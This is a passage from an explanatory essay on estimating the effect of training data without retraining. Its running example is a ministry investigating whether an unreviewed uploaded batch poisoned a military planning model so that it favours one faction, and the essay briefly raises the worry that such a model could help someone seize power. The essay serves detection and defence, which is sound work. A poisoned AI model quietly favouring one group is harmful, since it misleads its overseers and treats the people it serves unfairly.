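On two multiple-choice tests, the small models did no better than guessing, yet changes in their loss still matched changes in the large models' loss. Ettinger and colleagues rely on a similar effect. When a model is too small to solve a problem, they measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer instead of grading the answer it writes.

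The ministry could adapt this. A small model may write such poor supply schedules for everyone that the 600 pairs would be useless. The investigators could instead measure the probability the model assigns to the same thorough answer when the request comes from a faction officer and when it comes from somebody else. If training on the batch widens the gap, the batch is pushing the model towards favouritism.

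That would still fall short of showing what the large model would do. Khaddaj and colleagues compared completely different datasets, while the ministry's two recipes share 98.4% of their data. They also measured average predictions rather than dispositions, and the match between small and large models was much less reliable on individual SQuAD questions. Their largest model is tiny by current standards.

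A small model's p0 may also differ from the large model's. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the data mixture at which runs split into two clusters depended on the model's size. A small version of the planning model might therefore favour the faction in half of its clean reruns and the full-sized version in none, or the other way round. Small models are better for finding out which parts of the recipe push towards favouritism than for estimating how often the large model ends up with it.

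### Estimating the effect without retraining

Researchers can also take a finished training run and calculate roughly what would have happened without certain examples. The classic tool is the *influence function*. Imagine giving one training example slightly less weight. The best-fitting model would move a little, and so would its behaviour. The method calculates that small movement and extends it to the case where the example has no weight at all. If b is the behaviour and N the number of examples, then:

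change in b when the example is removed ≈ (1/N) × ∇b · H⁻¹∇L

∇L is the gradient of the loss on that example and describes how training on the example would change each weight. H, the *Hessian*, describes how steeply the total loss rises as the weights move, and so how strongly the rest of the data resists that change. ∇b describes how the behaviour responds to small changes in the weights. For the whole batch, the investigators would add up 4,000 such estimates.

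The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of weights. Large networks have no single best set, and developers usually stop training before reaching an optimum. The formula also ignores the order of training, which could matter a great deal here because the ministry's model went through reinforcement learning after the batch.

*Unrolling* deals with both problems by following the actual run. It starts with the change that an example made at its own step and calculates how each later step would have altered that change. With plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the change in a given direction by:

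1 − learning rate × curvature

If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 2, each step multiplies the change by 0.8, and only about 1% of it is left after 20 more steps. If the curvature is 0.01, each step multiplies the change by 0.999, and 98% is left after 20 steps. Later training therefore erases some of what the model learned from a batch and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

Exact unrolling has to store or recompute every training step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had about 300,000 weights. The paper's method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It needs only a few checkpoints (at most six in the paper's experiments), and it can estimate how examples from an early training stage affect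 a model that later went through another stage.

To test SOURCE, Bae and colleagues drew 100 random halves of a dataset, retrained at least five models on each half, and compared the results with each method's predictions. They did this for several tasks in image recognition, text classification and the prediction of numerical values. When each method could use only one training run, SOURCE's predictions matched the retraining results better than those of the other methods tested. Its lead was especially large for models whose training was stopped early or had two stages.

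Averaging the estimates from ten models with different random choices improved the agreement further. For the ministry, though, this defeats much of the purpose, because training ten models on the full recipe with new seeds means doing ten reference reruns. The largest model in these tests had 120 million weights.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a whole training stage in a similar way, by adding up the effects of its steps:

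effect of the stage ≈ Σ ∇b · Eₜ

Eₜ is the change that step t made to the final weights, after accounting for all later training. It doesn't depend on the behaviour, so investigators could calculate it once and reuse it for every question about the model.

Zhang and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining models with one stage skipped. On handwritten digits the average correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.95. On harder tasks, with three stages each, it varied:

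| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues was a little closer to the ministry's problem. A model that classifies comments as toxic or not can learn to react to words about race, gender or religion. The researchers divided the fine-tuning of such a model into ten stages and estimated how much each had contributed to this reaction. When they retrained the model without the three stages that seemed to contribute most, the reaction weakened.

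These correlations compare effects across many test items. A method that overestimated every effect by a factor of two would still have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation doesn't mean the ministry could trust an estimate that the batch added 18 points. The method also needs faithful logs, and it removes whole steps. If the program shuffled the batch into the other data, nearly every step would contain a few examples from the batch, so skipping those steps would skip most of the stage.

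Scale is another obstacle. The full calculation for a model with 7 billion weights would involve a matrix with about 200 billion billion entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximations such as treating each layer separately or looking at only the last one. They haven't shown that the method works for the largest language models.

Other results are much worse. When Khaddaj and colleagues used a different estimation method on a large set of photographs, the correlation with retraining was at most 0.21, which they attributed partly to the randomness of training. Ilyas and Engstrom got a much closer match, but they removed random examples and kept the seed fixed. The examples in the ministry's batch all push the model in the same direction, so the batch's effect could be much larger than a random sample's.

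### Why these estimates fail when seeds disagree

All these methods start from a finished training run and calculate how its outcome would change if the data changed slightly. They work well if every seed gives much the same model, but can give badly wrong answers if only some seeds produce the loyalty.

Suppose again that the ministry's models fall into two clusters, scoring about 68% and 50%. With the batch, nine seeds in ten end up in the biased cluster, and without it only three in ten do. If q is the share in the biased cluster, the average score is:

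q × 68% + (1 − q) × 50%

Removing the batch lowers the average from 66.2% to 55.4%. The entire 10.8-point drop comes from seeds that move from one cluster to the other.

An estimate calculated from the planning model describes small movements around that one model. It might show that removing the batch would lower the score from 68% to 67%, because the batch makes little difference within the biased cluster. The ministry would then clear a batch that had tripled the risk of favouritism. Averaging over ten models doesn't fix this, because each estimate still describes movement within a cluster. A run very close to the boundary might give an enormous estimate, but nobody should rely on it. Bae and colleagues warn that the effect of removing an example from a single run may be "noisy and idiosyncratic".

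Estimates can still help the ministry decide what to leave out of a clean rerun. If they point to 500 other examples that seem to push the model in the same direction as the batch, the investigators can inspect those before paying for the rerun. They shouldn't treat a low estimate as a reason to cancel the rerun.

### Investigating, or simply replacing the model

A force that distrusts a model can stop using it the same day, go back to an older one or buy another. It can stop the planning model from checking operational plans without knowing why the model favours the faction. Many repairs also make sense whatever the cause. The ministry can clarify "the responsible command", bring in graders from outside the faction and block unreviewed uploads, all for much less than $190 million. If it would do all this anyway, the reruns would mainly affect what happens to whoever uploaded the batch, and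 access logs and interviews are a cheaper place to start.

But if the ministry replaces the model without finding the cause, a saboteur may keep their job, and the fault may survive in whatever the new model shares with the old one. An older model from the same recipe may already have the fault. Buying from another supplier avoids these risks, but makes the ministry depend on a recipe it probably can't inspect.

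How much a rerun is worth depends on what an undiscovered saboteur could do. If the worst outcome would cost the country $10 billion, spending $190 million breaks even when it lowers the chance of that outcome by 1.9 percentage points, and spending $1.9 billion breaks even at 19 points. The larger sum is very hard to justify for a model that drafts supply schedules. But $10 billion may be far too low an estimate of the loss if the model controls weapons, since Davidson and colleagues worry that such a model could help someone seize power.

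The choice is also less stark because a clean rerun could itself produce a replacement. If the ministry withdraws the planning model, it will probably want to train another without the unreviewed batch anyway, so the extra expense begins with the second rerun. If the first rerun's model plans well and treats all the factions alike, the ministry can consider putting it into service while it decides whether to pay for more reruns. If that model still favours the faction, the ministry learns before deploying it that leaving out the batch wasn't enough.
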